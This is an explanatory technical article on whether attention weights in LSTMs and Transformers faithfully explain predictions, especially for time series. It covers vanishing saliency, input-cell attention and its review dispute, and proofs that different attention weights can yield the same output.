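# Attention weights as explanations in recurrent and other sequence models, and whether they reveal latent information in time series

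## What attention weights are and what it would mean for them to explain a decision

An attention mechanism is a component of a neural network that gives each part of an input a weight and passes on the weighted average. The weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so they look like shares of responsibility for the output, with a word weighted 0.6 seeming to account for 60% of it. Researchers have drawn the weights as heat maps since 2014 and have often presented these maps as explanations of a model's output. Since 2019 they have debated whether the maps do explain it. The debate began with text and now includes time series such as brain scans and machine vibrations, where two classes of recording may differ in a frequency, which can't be identified from any single moment.

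### Recurrent networks and the hidden state

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time. At each step it combines the current input with a vector left over from the step before. Hernández and Amigó (2021), in *Attention Mechanisms and Their Applications to Complex Systems*, write the step as

$$h_t = f(W_{ih}\,x_t + W_{hh}\,h_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, the matrices $W$ hold numbers that training adjusts, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The vector $h_t$ is the hidden state. Everything the network retains about the past has to fit into it, so $h_{20}$ depends on the twentieth input and, to some degree, on the nineteen before it.

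Plain recurrent networks lose early information quickly. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, slows this loss by adding three gates and a second vector called the memory cell. Each gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state. The forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, the input gate scales the new content before it is added, and the output gate sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. An LSTM still loses early information. If the forget gate is 0.9 at every step, about half a percent of a value is left after fifty steps.

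Many text models use a bidirectional LSTM, in which one network runs through the sequence from start to end and another runs from end to start. Joining their hidden states at each position gives a vector with context from both sides.

### Attention as a weighted average

The part of a model that turns inputs into hidden states is the encoder. Attention usually comes after it. For hidden states $h_1,\dots,h_T$ the mechanism computes a score $e_i$ for each, turns the scores into weights, and averages:

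$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{T}\exp(e_j)}, \qquad c = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_i h_i .$$

The formula on the left is the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The average $c$ is the context vector, and a final layer turns it into a prediction. The score measures how well $h_i$ matches a query vector $q$, such as the encoded question in a question-answering task. It is commonly computed with a small network, $e_i = v^{\top}\tanh(W_1h_i + W_2q)$, or a scaled dot product, $e_i = h_i\cdot q/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of entries in each vector. Ordinary training doesn't specify which words should matter, so the attention weights are whatever results from reducing the prediction error.

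Suppose a sentiment classifier receives the review "truly awful film" and the scores come out as 0, 2 and 1. (All the numbers here are invented.) Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. A heat map would mark "awful". To keep the arithmetic short, let each hidden state be a single number, negative for negative sentiment: −0.5, −0.9 and −0.8. Then

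$$c = 0.09(-0.5) + 0.67(-0.9) + 0.24(-0.8) \approx -0.84 .$$

"Film" is a neutral word, but its hidden state is −0.8 because the network processed it after "awful" and the state retains that negative information. If we swap the attention weights of the two words, the heat map highlights "film", but the context vector moves only from −0.84 to −0.80 and the prediction is still clearly negative.

Attention over the raw inputs behaves differently. If the inputs are 0, −1 and 0, with all the sentiment in "awful", the original weights give −0.67 and the swapped weights give −0.24. A weight on a raw input applies to that input alone, whereas a weight on a hidden state applies to everything the network has stored in that state. In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) call the weight on a recurrent state imprecise because part of it falls on the context.

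The formula is the same whichever vectors are averaged. Brauwers and Frasincar (2022), in *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning*, note that these vectors may come from a recurrent network, a simple linear transformation, or no transformation at all. Input-cell attention, the subject of the next section, works on the raw inputs seen so far and feeds its output into a recurrent cell.

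### How the weights came to serve as explanations

Attention began as a way to improve machine translation. Earlier neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and quality dropped on long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation. BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75 for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

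Bahdanau and colleagues also plotted the weights, and took these plots to show which source positions mattered more for each French word. In one plot, "European Economic Area" becomes "zone économique européenne", and the large weights run backwards through the English phrase, as French word order requires. They supported their reading by noting that the alignments agreed with intuition. They also described each vector as holding information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus near its own word. The weaker that focus is, the less literally the plot can be read, and the plot doesn't show how strong the focus is.

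In medicine, interpretability became a design goal. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, worked with the records of 263,683 patients and some 14.4 million visits, and predicted heart failure from diagnosis, medication and procedure codes. They saw the trouble with hidden states and designed around it. Each visit becomes a vector through a linear transformation only, so that visits don't mix, and the recurrent networks have a single job, which is to compute the weights. There are two sets: one attention weight $\alpha_j$ per visit, and a vector $\beta_j$ that scales each coordinate of the visit up or down. Choi and colleagues acknowledged that $\alpha$ alone tells which visit was influential "but not why". For the rest they derived the contribution of code $k$ in visit $j$:

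$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j\, W\!\left(\beta_j \odot w_k\right) x_{j,k},$$

where $w_k$ is the vector for that code, $W$ the output layer, $\odot$ multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and $x_{j,k}$ equal to 1 if the code is present. Apart from a constant, these contributions add up exactly to the score that the final function turns into a probability. The design cost almost nothing in accuracy. The chance of ranking a patient with heart failure above one without was 0.8705, against 0.8706 for a plain recurrent network.

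Choi and colleagues illustrated the result with one patient. Old skin complaints contributed little to the predicted risk and recent heart problems contributed a lot, while adding two suitable medications to the record lowered the predicted risk from 0.247 to 0.217. A clinician would find this plausible, but it is only one patient. The formula also holds $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed, although the networks compute both from the same codes, so $\omega$ leaves out the effect a code has by shifting weight towards another visit.

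By then the wider claim had become common. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quoted a typical version from 2016, that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and noted that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption behind it. For attention to count as an explanation, they proposed that the weights should agree with other measures of an input's importance, and that replacing the model's weights with counterfactual ones should change the output. Neither condition held consistently in their recurrent models.

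Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the comparison with other measures convincing but rejected the substitution test. They argued that a trained part of the model computes the weights, so weights supplied from outside do not belong to any trained model. They also held that attention may be an explanation without being the only one.

Bibal and colleagues reviewed the work that followed and found papers that add evidence against attention as explanation, papers that look for the cause of the problem, and papers that get different answers on different tasks. Some researchers criticize the tests, some have people judge the heat maps, and some change the model or its training so that the weights explain more. These groups often don't cite each other, and most papers rely on one or two tasks and their own choice of architecture. Nearly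 all the work in the review concerns language, so its results can be extended to time series only by argument. Despite the dispute, Hernández and Amigó wrote in 2021 that a matrix of weights makes a model interpretable, and Brauwers and Frasincar call each weight "a direct indication" of relative importance.

### Faithful and plausible

Much of this disagreement is about the word "explain". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that people may find an explanation convincing even if it is unfaithful or the model was wrong.

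Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction.

They also imagine a system that shows why testing on users won't detect the problem. It highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People do better with this system than without it because the odd highlights alert them to wrong answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with the computation. Comparing a heat map with words marked by human annotators fails for a similar reason, since annotators mark what ought to matter and the model may have relied on something else. By this standard, the examples of the French word order and the heart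 patient are evidence of plausibility.

Testing faithfulness is harder, because nobody can set a model's "reasoning" beside the heat map and compare them. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing tests, none of which they fully endorse:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's critique leans on this.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's substitution test leans on this.
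- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Every heat map needs this one.

Independence is a doubtful assumption for words and even more doubtful for time series, where a rhythm consists of relations between values. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect any explanation to fail a strict test of faithfulness somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model. They propose grading how faithful an explanation is on particular tasks and inputs instead of calling it faithful or unfaithful. No agreed measure has appeared since. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available proxies rest on different assumptions and their results vary with the task and the model.

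### Saliency maps

Attention weights are usually judged against a saliency map, which gives each input a score meant to show its effect on the output. The gradient method uses the absolute derivative $|\partial S/\partial x_{t,i}|$, which measures how fast the output $S$ would change under a tiny change in feature $i$ at time $t$. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a neutral baseline, such as all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by its difference from the baseline. This detects inputs whose effect has levelled off by the end of the path. Leave-one-out deletes an input, runs the model again and records the change in output.

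These methods also have faults. If two words carry the same information, leave-one-out can score both near zero, because the model can still use one when the other is removed. In recurrent networks, gradient scores for early time steps shrink towards zero. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) named this problem vanishing saliency in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*.

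*Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) tested saliency methods on synthetic series whose informative cells were known in advance, using only models with more than 95% accuracy. Most combinations of model and method failed to identify importance over time. Some saliency maps highlighted the right time steps but the wrong features within them. So when attention weights and a saliency map disagree, either could be wrong. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) calls the parallel between attention weights and feature importance "rather unclear".

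### Two meanings of "latent"

A network's hidden state is also called its latent state, meaning a vector inside the model that appears in neither the input nor the output. A latent feature, by contrast, is a property of the process that generated the data, such as the frequency or phase of a time series (phase is how far a wave has shifted along the time axis), and no single time step contains it.

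Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *What about the Latent Space?*, built artificial time series from sine waves and made the class depend on the frequency, phase shift or amplitude of the dominant wave. They also built series in which the class depends on a shapelet, a short stretch with a distinctive form. A heat map over time can show where a shapelet occurs, but frequency has no location to show. Working out how fast a wave oscillates takes several values, and almost any long enough stretch of the wave provides them.

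A recurrent network's hidden state is easy to confuse with the state of the system that produced the data, because the same equation can describe both. Hernández and Amigó write a dynamical system, whose next state depends on its present state and an outside input, as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t;\theta)$, which is also the form of a recurrent network. But training a classifier rewards only the correct class, so the network's $h_t$ need not resemble the system's state, and it may or may not encode the frequency. A large attention weight on $h_{40}$ shows that $h_{40}$ made up much of the average, but not what $h_{40}$ contained. The weights could therefore describe exactly how a network combines its hidden states and still not reveal the frequency.

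### What a heat map may show

Papers on attention in time series print heat maps that look alike but plot different quantities. The simplest maps plot the attention weights themselves. For a brain scan with measurements from a hundred regions, input-cell attention assigns weights to whole time steps, so a map of the weights can highlight a moment but not a region.

Other maps show gradients of a model that contains attention. Ismail and colleagues' maps do this, with a score for every region at every time step. Schröder and colleagues used the same mechanism in a classifier they call AttentionLSTM, but took the attention scores themselves as the explanation. A good result for the gradient maps would show that adding attention makes gradients more informative. It would not show that the attention weights are informative, or vice versa.

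Researchers can also compare an explanation with the true position of the signal, which they know when they plant an informative pattern at a chosen position in synthetic data. Ismail and colleagues score their gradient maps against a reference with 1 in every informative cell and 0 elsewhere. This reference marks every informative part of the data, whereas a faithful map marks only the parts the model uses. If a planted block covers thirty time steps but five are enough to tell the classes apart, a model may use only those five. A map that marks only those five would be faithful but would lose points for omitting the other twenty-five.

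## How input-cell attention works

Ismail and colleagues developed input-cell attention with brain scans in mind. A volunteer performs a task in a scanner, which records a time series with one feature per brain region, and an LSTM has to identify the task. A neuroscientist would want to know which regions mattered and when. Explanations of text models rarely need this much detail, because readers want one score per word, not one for each entry in the word's vector. The gradient maps of an ordinary LSTM were little help because they highlighted only the last few time steps of each scan. Ismail and colleagues traced this to the way gradients travel back through the network, and they addressed it by changing what the network receives at each step.

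### Why gradients fade in an LSTM

Written out in full, one step of an LSTM is

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_{x\tilde c}x_t + W_{h\tilde c}h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde c})\\
c_t &= f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot \tilde c_t\\
h_t &= o_t\odot\tanh(c_t).
\end{aligned}$$

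The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ can serve as the input, forget and output gates. The vector $\tilde c_t$ is the new content and $c_t$ is the memory cell.

The score $S$ for a class depends on the final hidden state $h_T$. A gradient map needs $\partial S/\partial x_t$ for every earlier input, so the chain rule has to run from $h_T$ all the way back to step $t$. The most direct path runs through the memory cell. If we hold the gates and the new content fixed, a small change in $c_{s-1}$ changes $c_s$ by $f_s$ times as much. Along this path the gradient is

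$$\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial h_T}\odot o_T\odot\left(1-\tanh^2 c_T\right)\odot\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\right]\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

The forget gate contributes one factor to the formula for each step between $t$ and $T$, while every other term appears once. With a gate of 0.9, 0.005 of the gradient remains after fifty steps, the same fraction as remains of the memory, and 0.00003 remains after a hundred. With a gate of 0.99, 0.37 remains after a hundred steps. Small differences in the gate therefore determine whether the start of a series shows up on the map.

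*Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) gives the forgetting time of a unit as $-1/\log f$, where $f$ is the value of its forget gate. This is about 9.5 steps for a gate of 0.9 and 99.5 for 0.99. Each entry of the memory cell has its own gate, so some entries can fade within a few steps while others in the same network last through the whole series.

Ismail and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a rougher route. They multiplied together the derivatives $\partial h_s/\partial h_{s-1}$ and expanded each into five terms, four of which contain a recurrent weight matrix such as $W_{hf}$. Those four, they argued, vanish over many steps if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix is below 1 (an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches certain vectors). That leaves

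$$\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\approx f_s\odot o_s\odot\left(1-\tanh^2 c_s\right).$$

A NeurIPS reviewer of Ismail and colleagues' paper wrote that it was unclear which terms vanish and why. The complaint has some substance, because an LSTM carries $c_{t-1}$ forward separately from $h_{t-1}$, so a chain of derivatives through $h$ alone misses the direct path through $c$. The approximation also applies the output gate at every step, whereas the direct path passes through it only at the end. With a forget gate of 0.99 and an output gate of 0.5, the approximation gives a factor of at most 0.495 per step and less than $10^{-15}$ over fifty steps, while the direct path gives 0.61. Ismail and colleagues were right that the forget gate controls the decay, but their formula greatly exaggerates how fast it happens.

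The eigenvalue condition is also imprecise. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio derived it in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) for plain recurrent networks, which have a single recurrent matrix. In those networks, the gradient vanishes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is below $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of the nonlinear function, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for $\sigma$. An LSTM has four recurrent matrices, each multiplied by gates that change from step to step, so the condition doesn't directly apply.

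*h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) exactly splits the LSTM's training gradients, which travel back along the same paths. Each step contributes a matrix $A_t + B_t$, where $A_t$ covers the path through the memory cell and $B_t$ covers every path through the hidden state. The entries of $B_t$ grow with the recurrent weights. Across many steps the gradient contains the product $(A_T+B_T)(A_{T-1}+B_{T-1})\cdots$, so when those weights are large, the $B$ terms need not vanish and can outweigh the rest.

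Kanuparthi and colleagues then randomly blocked gradients through the hidden state while training an LSTM to reproduce a few early symbols after a delay of 300 steps. The LSTM reached 100% accuracy with the blocking, compared with about 82% at best without it. So the path through the memory cell carries the long-range information, at least in that task, but its share of the gradient depends on the weights as well as the forget gate. An LSTM can therefore avoid vanishing saliency in principle.

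The problem is common in practice. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail and colleagues masked the inputs that various saliency methods ranked highest and measured how fast each model's accuracy fell. For ordinary LSTMs, no method's ranking did clearly better than a random one. *What about the Latent Space?* also warns that gradient-based maps of recurrent networks may mislead.

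A gradient map that fades toward the start of the series is not necessarily wrong. Pascanu and colleagues point out that when the derivative of a late state with respect to an early one goes to zero, a small change to the early state leaves the late one unchanged. If the network no longer stores information about the start of the series, a near-zero score there is faithful. But the gradient can also be near zero when the network has stored that information stably, and the map looks the same in both cases. *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* (Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues, 2020) cites an older result that a state vector of fixed size can't store information stably without making gradients vanish. For example, if a network stably stores the fact that an alarm sounded at step 3, making the alarm slightly louder changes nothing, so the gradient is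 near zero, although deleting the alarm would reverse the prediction.

### Attention before the cell

Input-cell attention leaves the LSTM's equations alone apart from the input. At step $t$ the model collects all the inputs so far in a matrix $X_t = [x_1,\dots,x_t]$, with one row per time step and one column per feature. It then computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(W_2\tanh\!\left(W_1X_t^{\top}\right)\right),\qquad M_t = A_tX_t ,$$

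and $M_t$ takes the place of $x_t$ in all three gates and in the new content. The forget gate, for example, becomes $f_t=\sigma(W_{Mf}M_t+W_{hf}h_{t-1}+b_f)$. The softmax runs along time, so each row of $A_t$ is a set of attention weights over steps 1 to $t$. Training adjusts $W_1$ and $W_2$ along with the rest of the network.

The formula comes from *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017), in which Lin, Feng and colleagues applied it once per sentence to the hidden states of a bidirectional LSTM. They wanted several weighted averages because a long sentence may have several parts that matter, and called each set of weights a hop. Ismail and colleagues use $r$ hops and describe $r$ as the number of time steps the mechanism attends to. A reviewer corrected this description, noting that a single hop can spread its weight over many steps, so $r$ is the number of sets of weights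 and doesn't limit how many steps the model can use.

The sizes below are for a series with 100 features at its sixtieth step. The number of hops, the size of the hidden state and the inner size $d_a$ are invented.

| Quantity | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs so far, $X_t$ | $t\times N$ | 60 × 100 |
| $W_1$ | $d_a\times N$ | 20 × 100 |
| $W_2$ | $r\times d_a$ | 5 × 20 |
| Attention weights, $A_t$ | $r\times t$ | 5 × 60 |
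| Weighted inputs, $M_t$ | $r\times N$ | 5 × 100 |
| Each input matrix of the LSTM, such as $W_{Mf}$ | $H\times rN$ | 50 × 500 |

$X_t$ and $A_t$ grow as the series goes on, but $M_t$ keeps its size. The model flattens $M_t$ into a vector of length $rN$ before passing it to the cell, which makes the LSTM's input matrices $r$ times as large as usual. To avoid this, Ismail and colleagues averaged $M_t$ over the hops in all their experiments to get a vector $\tilde m_t$ with $N$ entries.

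The averaging affects how the weights can be interpreted, because the average of several sets of non-negative weights that each sum to 1 is itself such a set. The LSTM therefore receives exactly what a single set could have given it. If one hop picks out step 10 and another picks out step 50, the cell gets a blend of the two and can't separate them. Lin and colleagues kept their hops separate and added a penalty, $\lVert AA^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$, which is large when two hops overlap or when one hop spreads its weight thinly. Ismail and colleagues mention no such penalty.

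Suppose a series has two features and its first three inputs are (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2). An ordinary LSTM receives (0, 2) at step 3 and has to rely on its memory for the rest. Let the attention weights at step 3 be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The cell then receives 0.7(3, 0) + 0.2(0, 1) + 0.1(0, 2) = (2.1, 0.4), in which the first input still dominates. At step 2 the weights would have been 0.78 and 0.22. The ratio of 0.7 to 0.2 stays the same, because the score of a time step depends only on the values at that step. For a single hop, the input to the cell is therefore a running average:

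$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \alpha_{t,t}\,(x_t - m_{t-1}),$$

where $\alpha_{t,j}$ is the weight on input $j$ at step $t$. One reviewer called the model "more of accumulative rather than sequential", since both the memory cell and its input now build up the series over time. The same reviewer found the name confusing, because the attention is over the inputs and has nothing to do with the contents of the cell.

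A single time step also has many attention weights. Input 7 receives one at step 7, another at step 8, and so on to the end of the series. Averaging over the hops leaves 5,050 weights for a series of 100 steps, so drawing a heat map with one value per time step requires either using only the weights from the last step or combining the weights from all steps. The maps in Ismail and colleagues' paper show gradients instead, so this choice doesn't arise.

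### The shorter gradient path

At the last step the cell receives an average of all the inputs, so the chain rule can go from the output to $m_T$ and from there straight to any $x_j$. For a single hop the second part of that path is

$$\frac{\partial m_T}{\partial x_j}=\alpha_{T,j}\left[I+(x_j-m_T)\,g_j^{\top}\right],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $g_j$ is the gradient of the score of step $j$ with respect to $x_j$. The identity matrix is there because $x_j$ is part of the average. The other term reflects the fact that changing $x_j$ also changes the attention weights. No forget gate appears, however early $j$ is. Ismail and colleagues describe this as a direct gradient path from the output to all input time steps.

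The attention weight multiplies the whole expression, so a time step with a weight near zero gets almost no gradient by this route. The design therefore makes attention weights and gradient maps agree to some extent. The agreement isn't exact, because the term in brackets differs from step to step and the same input also reaches the output through earlier averages.

A rough calculation for a series of 100 steps assumes that every forget gate is 0.9, attention is uniform, and the steps don't otherwise differ. Each input's contribution is the sum of its weights in the averages, each multiplied by the forget gates that follow. In an ordinary LSTM, the last input contributes 1 and the first contributes 0.00003. With input-cell attention, the first and fiftieth inputs each contribute about 0.11, while the last contributes only 0.01 because it enters a single average. Uniform attention therefore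 replaces the bias towards the end with a milder bias against the last few steps. Trained weights won't be uniform, so the actual contributions depend on what the model has learned.

Kerg and colleagues proved a related result for recurrent networks that attend to their own past hidden states. Without attention, the gradient would shrink exponentially. With uniform attention, and under mild assumptions on the recurrent matrix, it shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/T$. If the model instead attends to at most $\kappa$ past states at a time, and the longest chain of such links needed has length $d$, the bound is $1/\kappa^d$, so the length of the chain matters far more than the number of states attended to at each step. Input-cell attention reaches each input directly, so the $1/T$ bound should hold for it too, though the theorem doesn't cover attention over inputs.

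Attention over hidden states also shortens the gradient's path, and on planted signals Ismail and colleagues found no bias towards late steps with either kind of attention. But with attention over hidden states, the gradient at $h_{40}$ spreads back through the recurrence to the thirty-nine earlier inputs, which blurs the saliency map.

Kerg and colleagues add that attention weights usually start out uniform, so their bound describes the early part of training. Inputs from early in the series influence the weight updates from the beginning, and the network can learn to use evidence that an ordinary LSTM would never pick up. A clearer map from input-cell attention may therefore come from a model that makes its decisions differently, and it does not show what an ordinary LSTM does with the same series.

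### What the reviewers disputed

The most critical of the three NeurIPS reviewers described the method as "no more than an attention mechanism followed by an LSTM cell". The reviewer argued that the recurrence is unchanged, so its gradients still vanish and its weights learn nothing specific to the first time steps. The reviewer attributed the improvement in the maps to the attention at the last steps and said the method ignores most of the temporal structure. On this view, the method doesn't do what is described in the paper's title.

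The equations support much of this. The path through the memory cell is unchanged, and in the calculation above about three fifths of the first input's 0.11 comes from the averages at the last ten steps. But an input's score on a saliency map can stay large while the gradient through the recurrence vanishes. The title is right if "saliency" means these scores, but it would be wrong as a claim that the recurrence has improved.

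Ismail and colleagues disagreed with the reviewer that the last steps were responsible, and tested whether attention at the last few steps alone would be enough. They took synthetic series of 100 steps, with the informative block from step 30 to step 70, and applied input-cell attention only at the last 10 steps. Saliency reached further back than in an ordinary LSTM but still vanished. They concluded that the model has to attend to current and previous inputs at every step.

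The result is hard to reconcile with the short gradient path. At step 100 the average includes the whole informative block. Under the assumptions of the rough calculation, ten steps of attention would leave every input before step 90 with at least 0.07, so the map should level off rather than fade out. Perhaps the trained attention gave those inputs very little weight, but Ismail and colleagues' figures don't show the attention weights, so there is no way to check.

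The reviewer wasn't persuaded and proposed another cause. The LSTM receives raw inputs for 90 steps and averages for the last 10, so the change may have disrupted it. The change could be large, because the background noise in these series has a standard deviation of 1, while a uniform average of 90 such values has one of about 0.1. The reviewer was also unsure what the experiment involved and asked for more evidence. The published evidence is a gradient map of one sample, with no score for the map and no accuracy for the model. A better test would remove attention from the last ten steps and keep it everywhere else. If the maps stayed clear, the last steps could not be the whole cause.

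Another reviewer asked what would happen without the LSTM, since recurrence might be unnecessary if attention gives the output direct access to every input. After the reply, the critical reviewer similarly suggested testing attention followed by ordinary fully connected layers, or a model such as RETAIN, in which recurrent networks only compute the weights. Ismail and colleagues published neither comparison. Every model they scored on synthetic data contains an LSTM, combined with different kinds of pooling and attention.

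Their later benchmark included both the LSTM with input-cell attention and a Transformer, a network that uses attention without recurrence. The choice of architecture affected the quality of the saliency maps more than the choice of saliency method. However, the Transformer differs from the LSTM with input-cell attention in many ways besides lacking recurrence, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of recurrence.

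The conference accepted Ismail and colleagues' paper. The meta-reviewer judged that their reply had cleared up most of the critical reviewer's points, but noted "some perplexity about the experimental setting". The critical reviewer did not object to the synthetic data or the measures for scoring maps against it, and considered them the paper's main contributions.

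## What theory says attention weights can and cannot show

Part of the dispute can be settled from the equations, without training a network. Most published results concern attention over hidden states. Attention over raw inputs avoids some of the problems those results describe, but it has others that follow from how it computes its scores.

### Mixed inputs

In the review "truly awful film", part of the weight on "film" really belonged to "awful", because a hidden state also holds earlier inputs. A toy network with no gates and no nonlinear function makes it easy to calculate how much. Let $h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + x_t$, starting from zero. The average of the states is then

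$$c=\sum_i \alpha_i h_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_{i\ge j}\alpha_i\,0.9^{\,i-j}\Big)x_j ,$$

and the sum in brackets is the factor with which input $j$ really enters. Suppose the series has four steps and attention gives the last state a weight of 1. The heat map is blank except at step 4. But the four inputs enter with factors of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the last one has only 29% of the total. In a bidirectional network, later inputs would leak in as well. In an LSTM the factors depend on the gates, which change from series to series, so no fixed correction turns a map over states into a map over inputs.

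For comparison, Jain and Wallace included an encoder that doesn't have this problem. It transforms each word's vector separately, so the weight on a position applies only to the word at that position.

Mixing may explain some odd heat maps. In *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) report that punctuation made up 11% of the text in Yelp reviews but received 28.6% of their LSTM classifier's attention. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 10.5% and 34%. The hidden state at a full stop can summarize the sentence before it, even though the full stop itself carries no sentiment. When they trained the network to keep its hidden states distinct from one another, punctuation's share of attention on Yelp fell to 3.1%, which fits this explanation.

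Networks without recurrence also mix their inputs. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied BERT, a language model whose stacked Transformer layers each average over the whole text. They could usually identify which word a hidden vector had started as, though less reliably in later layers. A word's contribution to its own vector shrank from layer to layer but typically remained the largest single contribution. Brunner and colleagues object to drawing attention weights as links between words, as many papers do, because the weights link mixtures of words.

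### Different weights, same average

If three hidden states are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an average of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. A heat map would highlight the middle state in the first case and leave it blank in the second, but the rest of the network receives the same number and makes the same prediction.

To see how general this is, let $d_i$ be the change in the weight on state $i$, for $T$ states with $m$ entries each. The average stays the same if $\sum_i d_i h_i = 0$, which is one equation per entry, and the weights still sum to 1 if $\sum_i d_i = 0$. That makes $m+1$ linear equations in $T$ unknowns, so a change other than zero always exists when

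$$T > m+1 .$$

The new weights must also stay non-negative. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so a small enough change always satisfies this. In the example, the change is a multiple of (1, −2, 1), and the middle weight in the first set reaches zero when that multiple is 0.3.

Brunner and colleagues proved this for Transformers, where each layer runs several attention mechanisms, called heads, side by side. A head in the BERT model they used averages vectors with effectively 64 entries, so its weights stop being unique once a text is longer than 65 tokens (words or pieces of words). Joshi, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Context Sparsity*, derive the same condition for language models with very long inputs. Keeping every possible attention pattern distinct over a million tokens would take a vector with about a million entries. They conclude that such models should attend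 to only a few tokens at a time.

Recurrent text models meet the condition only on long texts. The LSTMs of Mohankumar and colleagues mostly have hidden states with 256 entries. Among the datasets they share with Jain and Wallace, hospital summaries of anemia patients average 2,188 words, far above the threshold, but sentences from film reviews average 19. For texts this short, the average usually determines the weights, unless some states happen to coincide or line up.

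A classifier with two classes usually bases its prediction on a single number $\theta\cdot c$, where $c$ is the average and $\theta$ holds the weights of the output layer. Keeping that number fixed takes one equation, instead of the $m$ needed to keep $c$ fixed, so with three or more states there are always other attention weights that give exactly the same prediction.

The model computes its attention weights, so anyone can read them off even if the output doesn't determine them, just as a receipt can correctly list the price of each item even though the total doesn't determine those prices. But non-uniqueness does rule out the claim that the prediction would have been different had the weights been different. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, consider that kind of claim essential to a faithful explanation. They also point out that having several possible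 sets of weights may be harmless in some tasks. For example, if a film review contains three clearly favourable passages, high attention on any one of them would be enough.

### Which alternatives can the model produce?

The argument so far allows any weights that sum to 1, but a model can produce only the weights that its scoring formula permits. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raised this objection to the proof by Brunner and colleagues in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*.

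The states 1, 2 and 3 illustrate the objection. With dot-product scoring and a query $q$, their scores are $q$, $2q$ and $3q$, so the weights rise steadily, fall steadily or are all equal. Of these, only equal weights give an average of 2. The model can't produce (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) or anything close to (0.5, 0, 0.5), which also give 2. Each average it can produce comes from only one set of weights within its range.

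This holds for states of any size, provided the model scores and averages the same vectors. Suppose two queries $q$ and $q'$ give weights $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ but the same average. Up to a constant, $\ln\alpha_i-\ln\alpha'_i$ equals $h_i\cdot(q-q')/\sqrt m$, and therefore

$$\sum_i(\alpha_i-\alpha'_i)(\ln\alpha_i-\ln\alpha'_i)=\frac{(c-c')\cdot(q-q')}{\sqrt m}=0 .$$

No term on the left can be negative, because the logarithm rises with its argument. Every term is therefore zero, and the two sets of weights are identical. The dot-product models of Jain and Wallace have this form. The proof doesn't cover scoring with a small tanh network, which is more flexible because the scores can peak or dip at the middle state.

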